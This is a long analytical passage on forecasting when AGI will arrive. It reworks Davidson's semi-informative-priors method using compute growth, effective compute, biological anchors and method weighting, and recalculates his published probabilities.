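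Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity. Much of the rest was used for other purposes, such as choosing posts and advertisements for Instagram. By simple arithmetic, 16 million H100s at 40% utilisation could have completed about 400 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year.

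The world's stock of computing power is currently a poor proxy for the leading developers' computing power because their share of it is changing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies whose combined share of the stock starts at a fifth and grows by a third each year. They would have two-fifths of the stock after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. Their growth would then have to slow to that of chip production as a whole. More recently, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

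The chip stock is therefore more useful for estimating the limit on future growth than for measuring past effort. A forecaster who assumes that the computation used in the largest training run will keep growing fivefold a year for a decade should check whether enough chips could be made.

### Effective compute

All of these series count physical operations, regardless of what the operations achieve. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new method needs a tenth of the operations to reach the same score as an old one, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method counts as 10²⁵. The underlying theory is that developers need a certain level of ability, and can substitute better methods for more computation, or the reverse, to reach it.

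Estimates of the efficiency gain, measured in doublings, differ by about a factor of two. The first row is an OpenAI result that Davidson uses. The others come from the language-model studies already discussed, converted arithmetically to common units.

| Estimate | Task and period | Total gain | Gain per year | Doublings per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ImageNet, seven years | 44× | 1.7× | 7.8 |
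| Earlier study re-examined by Gundlach and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× | 13.1 |
| Gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for | Language, 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 2.1× | 10.6 |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | About 15× | 1.57× | 6.5 |

Physical compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about 23 times in a decade. Adding efficiency would raise this to between 30 and 36 doublings, depending on the study. Patel and Han include better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of their total. None of the studies includes the roughly tenfold saving in pretraining that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods, which would add another 3.3 doublings. Epoch AI warns that this figure is rough and varies with the benchmark.

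Simply multiplying computation by an algorithm's efficiency factor may also be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the run. If that holds, an algorithm has no single efficiency factor, and a gain measured in a small experiment can't simply be applied to a large model. There is also hardly anything to measure for the early decades. Chess programs allow a comparison over several decades, but no single test covers language, vision and reasoning from 1956 to the present.

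The main difficulty is circular reasoning, which better data would not remove. Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a new method needs to reach an old score. Effective compute would solve the puzzle of GPT-5, for instance, by counting its pretraining as about ten times what it was, but the factor of ten comes from observing that models trained this way perform as well as larger ones. Capability therefore rises with effective compute because the measure has already been adjusted to match performance.

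Effective compute has a serious fault as the basis for a forecast from failures, because the more often researchers fail to find better methods, the fewer attempts they appear to have made. Suppose laboratories spend $9 billion on experiments in a year and none of them works. Measured by total R&D compute, that was a year of heavy effort without AGI, which is a reason to think AGI is harder than it seemed. Effective compute would rise little or not at all, so the year would count as little or no failure.

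Using effective compute also risks double counting, because better algorithms are largely what researchers produce, and Davidson already gives researcher-years their own weight in his combined estimate. Effective compute fits better in an inside view such as Cotra's, which estimates when developers will reach a specified level of ability. For the hermit's count, it is safer to measure effort in physical operations and treat better algorithms as a possible result of that effort.

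## Turning growth in computation into trials

Forecasting AGI from growth in computation requires deciding how much growth counts as one attempt at AGI. Davidson counts each 1% increase in the largest training run as a trial, so a run ten times the size of the previous record counts as about 231 trials.

### Why a trial is a percentage

The definition comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's version, technology advances faster when more researchers work on it. Davidson puts compute in the researchers' place:

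Ȧ = δ · Ċ · *A*ᵠ

*A* is the level of AI technology, and Ȧ is how fast it rises. *C* is the largest amount of compute anyone has used on one system so far, and Ċ is how fast that record rises. The constant δ converts compute into technology. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Each advance makes the next one easier if φ is positive and harder if φ is negative, perhaps because researchers find the easy ideas first.

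Davidson assumes that φ is below 1. If it were exactly 1, each extra FLOP would raise technology by the same percentage, and steadily growing research effort would make technology's growth rate rise. In the twentieth century, however, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. Davidson applies this evidence about researchers to compute without separate support.

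When φ is below 1, the equation has a simple solution:

*A* = *k* · *C*ᵐ, where *m* = 1/(1 − φ) and *k* is a constant.

If φ is 0.5, then *m* is 2, and 1% more compute raises technology by 2.01%. If φ is −1, the same increase raises it by about 0.5%. For either value, a 1% increase in compute brings the same percentage gain in technology in 1960 as in 2020. Davidson also assumes that each 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of yielding AGI, so the chance is also the same for each 1% rise in compute. The exact value of φ isn't needed, because it only changes the size of that unknown chance.

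The model shows what one has to assume for 1% steps to make sense, but it can't show that the assumption is true, because nobody has a scale for measuring a 1% rise in AI technology.

The solution also assumes that technology was at zero when compute was, which Epoch AI points out is false. If technology had a head start, the earliest increases in compute added little to it. Suppose the head start was worth 10¹⁵ FLOP. The roughly 30 doublings from a dollar's worth of compute in 1956 to a run of that size would then have advanced technology only as much as one later doubling. A forecaster who believed this would count about 28 failed doublings up to GPT-3 instead of 59, much as if the count had started later.

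### From failures to a probability

Let 1/*N* be the first-trial probability, *s* the number of virtual successes and *n* the number of trials that have failed. The chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*N* + *n*/*s*).

Like Laplace's rule, the formula is a frequency that includes imaginary observations. It adds *sN* of them, of which *s* are successes, so the first trial has a 1/*N* chance of success. After *n* real failures, there are *sN* + *n* observations and still *s* successes, and dividing the successes by the observations gives the formula. With *N* at 300 and 64 failed years, lowering *s* from 1 to 1/2 reduces the next year's chance from 1/364 to 1/428.

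Under this rule, starting with a lower probability of success has the same effect as seeing more failures. In Davidson's example, one person starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and sees ten failures, while another starts at 1/20 and has seen none. Both now give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success, and ten more failures would lower both estimates to 1/30.

A forecast usually covers many trials. With one virtual success, write β for *N* − 1, which is the number of imaginary failures. The next trial fails with probability (β + *n*)/(β + *n* + 1), the one after it with probability (β + *n* + 1)/(β + *n* + 2), and so on. When one multiplies *m* of these fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and only (β + *n*)/(β + *n* + *m*) remains. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is therefore

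*m*/(β + *n* + *m*).

If each calendar year is a trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, β is 299. After 64 failed trials, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's published figure. Under Laplace's rule, β is 1 and the chance is 16/81, or about 20%, a result Davidson rejected.

β is easier to think about than the first-trial probability, because it is also the number of trials that would have given even odds at the outset. After *n* failures, even odds require another β + *n* trials. Failure therefore pushes the halfway point further away, one trial for each trial that fails.

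### One percent, a doubling or a factor of ten

The size of the step makes no difference as long as one converts β and everything else to match. The table uses Davidson's cautious forecast of spending and a β of 90 doublings, which is roughly what his central inputs imply.

| One trial | β | Failures, 1956–2020 | Trials, 2020–2036 | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
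| A 1% increase | 6,269 | 4,110 | 766 | 0.016% | 6.9% |
| A doubling | 90 | 59 | 11 | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| A factor of ten | 27.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 3.6% | 6.9% |

The first-trial probability changes by a factor of more than 200 between the top and bottom rows, but the forecast stays the same because it depends only on the ratios between the other three numbers. Laplace's rule goes wrong because it keeps β at 1 whether a trial lasts a month or two years, so a forecaster who changes the unit also unintentionally changes how hard AGI is assumed to be. Davidson's calculations use steps of 0.01%, and smaller steps would not change his results.

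### What fixed steps would do

A forecaster could instead count a fixed amount of compute as one trial. The growth model would imply this definition if φ were exactly 1, but Davidson sees no evidence for that value.

If one trial is the amount of compute used to train GPT-3, the history up to 2020 contains one failure. The language model that held the record in 2007 used about 1/220,000 as much compute as GPT-3, so everything before deep learning adds almost nothing to the count. On Davidson's cautious forecast, the largest run in 2036 uses about 2,174 times as much compute as GPT-3's, which adds 2,173 trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 68% if β is 1,000 trials, 18% if it is 10,000, and 2% if it is 100,000. Ignoring past failure would leave all three figures unchanged, so the forecast would depend entirely on the guess about β.

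Davidson rejects fixed steps because they commit a forecaster too strongly to one order of magnitude for the computation AGI needs. Before any failures, the chance that AGI needs at most *n* trials is *n*/(β + *n*), which reaches 50% when *n* = β. With fixed steps, the chance that AGI needs between a tenth of β and ten times β trials is therefore 10/11 − 1/11, or 82%. With proportional steps and a β of 90 doublings, the chance that the computation needed is within a factor of ten of the 50% point is only about 2%.

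Fixed steps also give implausible probabilities when compute keeps growing. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, four-fifths of each new record is growth since the year before. Once the total is far above β, the rule gives AGI an 80% chance every year, no matter how many years of failure came before. Davidson objects to counting single researcher-years on the same grounds. Even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, that method would give the same chance of success in the next year.

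With proportional steps, a β of 90 doublings and 59 failures, the chance of AGI within the next 58 doublings is 58/207, or 28%. Those 58 doublings would take the largest run from GPT-3's size to 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used. The rule therefore gives a 72% chance that AGI needs more computation than evolution did. Anyone who regards evolution as a generous upper limit will find that far too high. Davidson accepts that his rule suits forecasters with no such limit in mind. For those who have one, he recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude below it.

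### AGI is not a lottery

Many people first object to this method that nobody develops a technology through random draws. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in any number of attempts. Thomas Edison's search through thousands of plant fibers for a good filament did resemble a series of draws, but it came decades after the first electric lamps. An invention's chance of complete success is close to zero until its prerequisites are in place, and then it rises sharply. On this view, a "first trial" has no meaning, because nobody in 1956 raised the spending on a computation from $1 to $1.01 and checked whether AGI had appeared.

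The rule also assumes that nothing researchers learn in one trial makes the next more likely to succeed, which Davidson accepts is unrealistic.

The complaint about the first trial is easier to answer. Because the size of the step doesn't matter, a forecaster can leave the first trial out and ask the hard but meaningful question of how much growth in compute would have given even odds in 1956.

Davidson has a similar reply to the larger complaint. The expression *n*/(β + *n*) gives a probability for each amount of compute that AGI might require, and a forecaster can adopt that curve directly without believing that research consists of draws. This removes the false assumption, but Davidson concedes that it also removes the reason for choosing this curve over any other. His defense then depends on other reasonable curves giving similar answers. He expects them to change the probability by less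 than a factor of two, but admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

He supports it with a model in which AGI requires several independent tasks, each with its own update rule. The chance of finishing all of them is tiny in the first years and rises later. He sets the tasks' difficulty so that the chance of AGI within the first hundred years stays the same as before. When each trial is a calendar year and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one task, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The chance rises with more tasks because the model shifts probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades.

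As in Davidson's step-by-step models, the result changes if the forecaster knows how many tasks remain. Suppose a forecaster knows that three independent tasks are still unsolved after 64 years of trying, and applies Laplace's rule to each. The chance of finishing all three by 2036 is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single task. It would be 0.8% even if researchers had already completed 997 other tasks, because success at one task doesn't change the model's estimate for another. Davidson takes this as a sign that independence is a strong assumption.

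### Does the factor of two hold?

Davidson compares his rule with two alternatives that start from the same first-trial probability. In one, the forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the next year, however many years have passed without it. In the other, a forecaster in 1956 considers AGI equally likely to arrive in any year up to some final date. The last column below corrects his figures.

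| First-trial probability | Davidson's rule | Estimate never lowered | Equally likely every year, as published | The same, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% | 44% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The published figures for equally likely years give the chance, as of 1956, of AGI arriving between 2020 and 2036, which is 16 times the first-trial probability. They don't take the failures up to 2020 into account, although Davidson says they do. If AGI was equally likely in each of a hundred years and 64 have passed without it, 36 remain, and 16 of those come before the end of 2036. The chance is then 44%, five times the result of his rule. Davidson could answer that this forecaster is certain of AGI by 2056, while the hermit has no such end-point. For first-trial probabilities of 1/300 and below, the factor of two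 still holds after this correction.

Davidson ran these comparisons on calendar years, so they don't test compute directly. The next table applies the formulas to doublings of compute instead. Each row assumes even odds of AGI within 90 doublings of the 1956 starting point, then updates on 59 doublings without AGI and gives the probability of AGI in the next 11.

| What the forecaster assumes | Chance of AGI in the next 11 doublings |
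|---|---|
| Davidson's rule with half a virtual success | 5.7% |
| Davidson's rule with one virtual success | 6.9% |
| Two independent tasks | 8.0% |
| A known, fixed chance at every doubling | 8.1% |
| Equally likely at any doubling up to the 180th | 9.1% |
| Ten independent tasks | 9.3% |
| A bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 doublings | 12% |
| A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 doublings | 2.2% |

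All but the last are within a factor of two of the 6.9%, and most are higher. Davidson lists the bell curve, a log-normal distribution over compute, among the shapes he did not explore. The narrow version breaks his limit because it assumes the forecaster knows the compute requirement to within a factor of about a thousand either way. If that forecaster put the middle of the curve at 71 doublings instead of 90, the answer would rise from 2.2% to 39%. The claim therefore holds for people as uncertain as the hermit, but not for anyone with a fairly definite idea of how much compute AGI needs.

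It also fails for optimists. Some of the inputs that Davidson considers imply even odds after only about 18 doublings, which the largest run passed long ago. His rule then gives 12.5% for the next 11 doublings, while a fixed chance at every doubling gives 34%. Both forecasts start from the same view of how hard AGI looked in 1956, but only Davidson's rule lowers the chance per doubling to account for the 41 doublings that have failed to produce it. The more surprising that record of failure is, the more the result depends on how the forecaster responds to it.

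In one calculation, Davidson starts the count at 10²¹ FLOP and assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time the largest run matches evolution's 10⁴¹. His rule then gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036 on cautious spending and 22% on aggressive spending. Spreading 80% of the probability evenly over the same orders of magnitude, and leaving 20% for larger requirements, gives 15% and 29%. The different curve and the added confidence that evolution's total would be enough together raise the result by at most a third. The choice of inputs matters more here than the shape of the curve, since his rule gives only 7% and 13% when the count starts in 1956 and he uses his central first-trial probability.

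## Setting the inputs and calculating the probability

To use his rule, Davidson needs three numbers: the growth in compute that has already occurred without producing AGI, the growth still to come, and β, the growth that would have given even odds of AGI at the outset. He takes the first from historical records and the second from a guess about future prices and budgets. He sets β in two ways, by converting an estimate about ordinary scientific research into compute and by using amounts of computation from biology.

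### Past growth and future budgets

The calculations are easiest in factors of ten, each about 3.3 doublings. The 59 doublings up to 2020 equal 17.7 factors of ten, 11 from falling prices and 6.7 from rising spending. For 2020 to 2036, Davidson's forecasts come to 3.3 factors of ten in his low-spending case, where the largest run costs $100 million, and 6.3 in his high-spending case, where it costs $100 billion. He gives the two cases nearly equal weight.

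The price history is not fully settled. A footnote in the copy of the report on Open Philanthropy's old website puts the fall in price since 1956 at 13.5 factors of ten instead of 11. Using 13.5 would lower the results of the methods that start counting in 1956 by at most about a tenth.

### Converting research effort into compute

The first route to β starts from the calendar estimate. A chance of 1/300 in the first year means even odds within 299 years, provided that AI research grows like a typical field. Davidson bases typical growth on American research as a whole, where the effective number of researchers rose by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, the total number of researcher-years doubles about 18.2 times in 299 years, so the odds of AGI become even after about 18.2 doublings.

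He converts research into compute with a factor X, the number of doublings of the largest training run that are equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years. He estimates X from OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet 44-fold in seven years, which is 5.5 doublings of efficiency. If total researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they doubled about once in that time, so X is about 5.5, and he uses 5.

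Even odds then require 5 × 18.2, or 91 doublings of compute, which is 27.3 factors of ten. In the low-spending case, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

3.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) = 6.8%.

High spending gives 12%. If X is 1, β falls to 5.5 factors of ten, and the results are 13% with low spending and 21% with high spending. All four results are within a percentage point of the published figures. The next table lists the published figures for a range of starting assumptions, with the low-spending figure first in each pair and the high-spending figure second.

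| Chance of AGI in the first year | Counting calendar years | Compute, X = 1 | Compute, X = 5 | Compute, X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15%, 25% | 11%, 20% | 8.7%, 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 13%, 22% | 7.0%, 13% | 4.4%, 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 8.6%, 15% | 3.0%, 5.5% | 1.6%, 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 4.4%, 8.1% | 1.1%, 2.1% | 0.6%, 1.1% |

When X is 1, even a starting chance of 1/3000 a year leads to a probability of 4% or 8%, because compute has grown much faster than research in a typical field. When X is 10, that advantage almost disappears in the low-spending case.

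An X of 5 may seem low on compute for a method that treats compute as the driver of progress. But X compares one doubling with another, and compute has doubled far more often. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year from 1956 to 2020, they doubled fewer than 10 times while compute doubled 59 times. Dividing 59 by 5 gives the equivalent of nearly 12 doublings of research, so compute would still have contributed more. (A footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy defines X as the effect of compute divided by the effect of research, which is upside down. The calculations use it correctly.)

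The ImageNet result is weak evidence for X. Davidson notes that the measurement misses some of what researchers contribute, such as new architectures, and that counting it would make X larger. But the researchers who improved ImageNet programs had more compute for their experiments each year, so some of the gain may be due to compute, which would make X smaller.

Other measurements of algorithmic progress also give different values of X. With researcher-years still growing by 11% a year, Patel and Han's results for small language models imply an X of about 4, and the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues re-examined implies an X of nearly 9. In the low-spending case, these values give probabilities of about 8% and 5%.

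The growth rate assumed for a typical field matters just as much. Davidson also tries 8.6% a year, near the top of the range for individual fields, because total research may be growing more slowly than most of the small fields within it. This roughly doubles β. With X at 5, the low-spending result falls to 4.5%, barely above the calendar estimate of 4.2%. Epoch AI thinks the most important part of the method is the choice of comparable technologies and these upward adjustments for other units.

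### Why compute gives more than the calendar

If 27.3 factors of ten in compute are equivalent to 299 years of typical research, one factor of ten is equivalent to about 11 years. In the low-spending case, compute growth from 1956 to 2020 then counts as 193 years of typical research, and growth from 2020 to 2036 counts as 36 or 37. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 36.5/(299 + 193 + 36.5), or 6.9%. Counting calendar years instead, with 64 years of failure by 2020 and 16 years remaining, gives 4.2%. Compute grows more slowly after 2020 than before in this case, so the higher probability must come from the rate used to convert compute into years of research.

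This calculation includes three times as many failures as one based on calendar years, but also more than twice as many attempts over the next 16 years. Because β is large, the extra attempts raise the probability more than the extra failures lower it. With a small β the failures would matter more, which is why raising the first-year chance from 1/300 to 1/100 at X = 1 adds only two or three percentage points.

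### Anchors from the brain and from evolution

The second way to set β is based on how much computation biology used to produce general intelligence, rather than on research effort. Davidson calls these biological comparisons highly speculative and says he does not literally believe any of them. He includes them because they give results broadly similar to those of the first method.

Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would match what a human brain does, though with great uncertainty. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up and learning. On the *lifetime* hypothesis, there is a 50% chance of AGI by the time someone trains a system with that much compute. On the *evolutionary* hypothesis, the chance reaches 50% at 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the compute used by evolution.

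A third hypothesis sets the start-time. The first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. Two weeks is about 10⁶ seconds, so nobody could develop AGI with less than 10²¹ FLOP. Failures below that level are not evidence of how difficult AGI is, so the count of failures should begin at 10²¹ FLOP.

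Davidson uses the late start for the evolutionary hypothesis and 1956 for the lifetime hypothesis. Swapping the two start dates shows how much the probability depends on this choice.

| Even odds at | Count starts at | β, in factors of ten | Failed growth by 2020 | AGI by 2036, low spending | AGI by 2036, high spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP | One dollar's worth in 1956 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 8.5% | 15% |
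| Evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 20 | 2.5 | 13% | 22% |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP | One dollar's worth in 1956 | 35.2 | 17.7 | 5.9% | 11% |
| Lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 3 | 2.5 | 38% | 54% |

The published results for the first row are slightly higher, at 8.9% and 16%. Those for the second row match.

The evolutionary hypothesis assumes that AGI may need vastly more compute, yet it gives the higher probability in the combinations he uses because its count starts later. A forecaster who accepted the lifetime hypothesis in 1956 would have given AGI a 49% probability of arriving by 2020, so its absence lowers the forecaster's estimate considerably. A forecaster who started at 10²¹ FLOP would have given it only 11%, so its absence lowers the estimate less. If the count starts in 1956 for both hypotheses, the lifetime hypothesis gives the higher probability.

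Davidson rejects the combination in the last row. In Open Philanthropy's copy, which puts that combination's results at 30 to 50%, he gives two reasons. First, a gap of only three orders of magnitude between the start and the 50% point implies too much precision for such speculative figures. Second, someone who accepts the lifetime hypothesis also tends to think that AGI might run on much less compute than a brain, which contradicts the reason for starting late. These are good reasons to leave out the 38% and 54%, but the method's highest results then depend on a judgment about which assumptions can be combined.

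The two-week testing period matters much less. Shortening it to two days would lower the evolutionary result in the low-spending case from 13% to 12%, and extending it to a year would raise the result to 15%.

### What a late start leaves out

AlexNet used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012, and in 2017 AlphaGo Zero used about two-thirds as much as GPT-3 later did. The largest training run therefore passed 10²¹ FLOP between those years. Starting the count at that point excludes more than fifty years of failed AI research, including almost everything that earlier sections reconstructed from old machines and papers.

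When the calculation counts calendar years, the start-time makes little difference unless it is very early. With a first-year chance of 1/300, counting from 2000 gives a 4.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson chose 2000 because a machine with the computing power of a brain first cost about $1 billion that year. Counting from 1956 gives 4.2%, and counting from 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, gives 4.1%. Counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, gives 2.3%.

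The result drops to 0.2% if one argues that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC and counts an ancient year as equal to a modern one. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress leaves only 139 to 220 trials before 1956, which brings the result back to about 3%. Very early starts hardly matter for compute, because there were no digital computers before the 1940s.

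Starting the count late changes the result much more for compute, especially for someone who thought AGI was fairly easy. If X is 5 and the count begins at 10²¹ FLOP with the same β, the low-spending result rises from 7% to 10%. If X is 1, it rises from 13% to 30%. The failures from 1956 to 2020 are the main reason an optimistic forecast isn't higher, and a late start excludes most of them.

### An even spread below evolution

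Many readers find it too cautious to give evolution's total only a 50% chance of being enough. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and a designer might expect to do better. But Davidson's rule works poorly if the figure is raised to 90%. Its probabilities have a long tail, so leaving only 10% above 10⁴¹ FLOP puts much of the probability near the start. β falls from 20 factors of ten to 2.2, and the chance of AGI by 2036 in the low-spending case rises from 13% to about 42%.

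The even spread he recommends for someone with a firm upper limit is called a *log-uniform* distribution. There are 20 factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Setting aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more computation than evolution used leaves 80%, or 4% for each factor of ten.

Open Philanthropy's copy shows the calculation for the update. By 2020, the largest run had covered 2.7 of the 20 factors of ten without success. (The figures in the main text give 2.5, which makes almost no difference.) Those 2.7 factors held about 11% of the probability, so dividing the original 4% per factor by the remaining 89% gives about 4.5% for each further factor. Low spending covers 3.3 more factors, for a probability of 15%, and high spending covers 6.3 more, for 28%.

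Under the log-uniform distribution, each factor of ten that passes without AGI raises the chance that the next one will produce it, whereas under the beta rule, used in the main method, each failure lowers that chance. The chance rises because the remaining probability is spread over fewer factors. If ten of the twenty factors had passed without AGI, each of the others would have a 6.7% chance. A forecaster should use this version only if they really believe in the upper limit, since the limit makes the probability rise.

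### How the average comes to 15%

Davidson gives the four methods equal weight. These are his published figures.

| Method | Start of the count | Low spending | High spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from research, X = 5 | 1956 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10²¹ FLOP | 15% | 29% |
| Average | | 11% | 20% |

Over both spending cases, the two methods that start in 1956 average about 11%, and the two that start late average about 20%. The average of these two figures is 15.5%, which he reports as 15%. Because two of the four methods he chose start late, a late start gets half the weight.

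With low spending, the probability rises in stages from the calendar-based estimate of 4.2%. Converting research into compute raises it to 7%, averaging that result with the lifetime anchor raises it to 8%, and adding the two late-start methods raises it to 11%. High spending raises it further, to 15%.

The number of virtual successes matters mainly to forecasters who count failures from an early date. When Davidson used half a virtual success instead of one, a central estimate that counted from 1956 fell from 12% to 9%, but the average that gave half its weight to a late start fell only from 15% to 14%. A late start leaves few failures to count, so it makes little difference how strongly the forecaster responds to them.

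### Adding the growth since GPT-3

Training computation doubled 10.7 times from GPT-3 to Grok 4, an increase of 3.2 factors of ten. That is nearly all of the increase in the low-spending forecast for 2036. Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million was already five times Davidson's low figure for that year, though far below the high one.

Counting this growth as further failures brings the total since 1956 to 20.9 factors of ten, or 5.7 if the count starts at 10²¹ FLOP. The table gives the chance that AGI appears within the next one, three or five factors of ten, assuming it has not appeared already.

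| Method | 1 more factor of ten | 3 more | 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from research, X = 5 | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Conversion from research, X = 1 | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Lifetime | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| Evolution | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Log-uniform | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| Average without the X = 1 row | 3% | 10% | 16% |

Training compute would grow by roughly one more factor of ten by 2036 if budgets stayed at Grok 4's level and prices fell as Davidson expected. Growth of three factors of ten would come close to his $100 billion case. Five factors of ten would go well beyond it, and would take about seven years if training compute grew fivefold a year. The table has no dates because that growth may already have slowed.

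AGI's failure to arrive in the past few years lowers these probabilities only slightly. With X at 5, the method had given AGI about a 7% chance of arriving during the growth in computation from GPT-3 to Grok 4, so its absence is hardly surprising. The chance for the next factor of ten fell from 2.2% to 2.0%. A much larger change is that a large part of the growth Davidson expected by 2036 has already happened, so less of it remains.

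Using a newer, larger run would not change the probability much either. The upper estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would add 0.4 factors of ten to the failures and lower the 6% in the first row by about 0.05 percentage points.

People disagree about whether the best current systems are already AGI, so counting the recent runs as failures is open to dispute. Neither high scores on difficult tests nor a single odd failure settles whether a system meets Davidson's definition. The rule estimates the chance of a first success, so it no longer applies for someone who thinks a current system meets the definition. Someone who gives this a probability of 10% would apply the table to the other 90%.

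### Revising the weights after failure

A forecaster who is unsure whether to count years, researchers or compute can take a weighted average of the probabilities from the three methods. As failures to build AGI accumulate, the weights have to shift away from the methods that gave AGI a higher probability of arriving by now, because those have predicted worse.

Davidson explains why with the example of a button. Suppose the button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and you consider the two possibilities equally likely. The chance that the first three presses are all silent must be at least 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the button never works. But if you never revise your probabilities, you give each press a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. This contradicts the 50% minimum. After each silent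 press, you should raise your probability that the button is broken.

One row of his results applies this to AGI. It initially gives equal weight to calendar years, with a first-year chance of 1/300, and to compute, with X set to 1 and a start in 1956.

| | Calendar years | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of no AGI by 2020 | 82% | 24% |
| Weight in 2020 | 77% | 23% |
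| Chance of AGI by 2036, high spending | 4.2% | 22% |

Each rule's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the chance of no AGI by 2020 under that rule. This update lowers the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 8.3%. A compute rule that starts late can gain weight, because little of the growth in compute that failed to produce AGI counts against it. When Davidson paired calendar years with the evolutionary anchor, the weight on compute rose from 50% to 55%.

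His overall estimate uses the same procedure but leaves out the log-uniform method. It assumes that the largest run costs $1 billion by 2036, which means growth of 4.3 factors of ten after 2020. Recalculating the estimate by hand gives the following breakdown.

| Rule | Initial weight | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Percentage points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
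| Researcher-years | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, X = 5 | 5% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime | 10% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolution | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2.9 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The total matches his published 7.5%, which he also reports as 8%, to within rounding. Compute began with 30% of the weight but contributes more than half of the total probability. The evolutionary anchor alone contributes nearly two-fifths, so the combined estimate depends heavily on one biological comparison and its late start.

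The same weights give an updated estimate if we assume that 2026 ends without AGI, add Grok 4's run to the failures and let researcher-years keep growing by 11% a year. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then about 3% if compute grows another tenfold, 5% if it grows a thousandfold and 6% if it grows 100,000-fold. These probabilities are based only on how much effort has gone in and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, not on anything learned about the abilities of AI systems.

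Weighting the units also treats them as competing accounts of what drives progress, although research and compute surely work together. Davidson suggests a combined trial as future work, and his X makes a rough version possible. With X at 5, each doubling of compute counts as a fifth of a doubling of researcher-years. Adding the two gives 9.6 + 11.7, or 21.4 doublings, up to 2020, and another 4.6 with low spending or 6.6 with high spending from 2020 to 2036. The calculation still assumes even odds of AGI within the first 18.2 doublings, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10% with low spending or 14% with high spending.

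In the low-spending case, the combined result is higher than the 8% from counting researchers alone or the 7% from counting compute alone. The two inputs together advance AI faster than either would by itself, and the many extra past failures only partly offset this. But the calculation assumes that a typical field had no comparable growth in its equipment. If better instruments were also speeding up the other sciences, the 299 years already include some of that help, and the combined count overstates the contribution of AI's computers.

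## Checking how much inside view has entered

Davidson's hermit, who went into isolation in 1956, is supposed to forecast AGI without any theory of how people will build it. Counting computation seems to break that condition. The yearly messages could have reported many other growing quantities, such as the size of computer memories or the number of facts people had typed into databases. Choosing computation, and giving every 1% increase the same chance of success, amounts to a theory of where AGI comes from. Someone who agreed with McCarthy that the field mainly lacked ideas would learn very little from the computation figures.

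Davidson partly accepts this. He says his unit assumes a "specific hypothesis", namely that the largest training run drives progress. In a footnote, he describes the belief that computation matters as "extending the stock of knowledge" available to the hermit.

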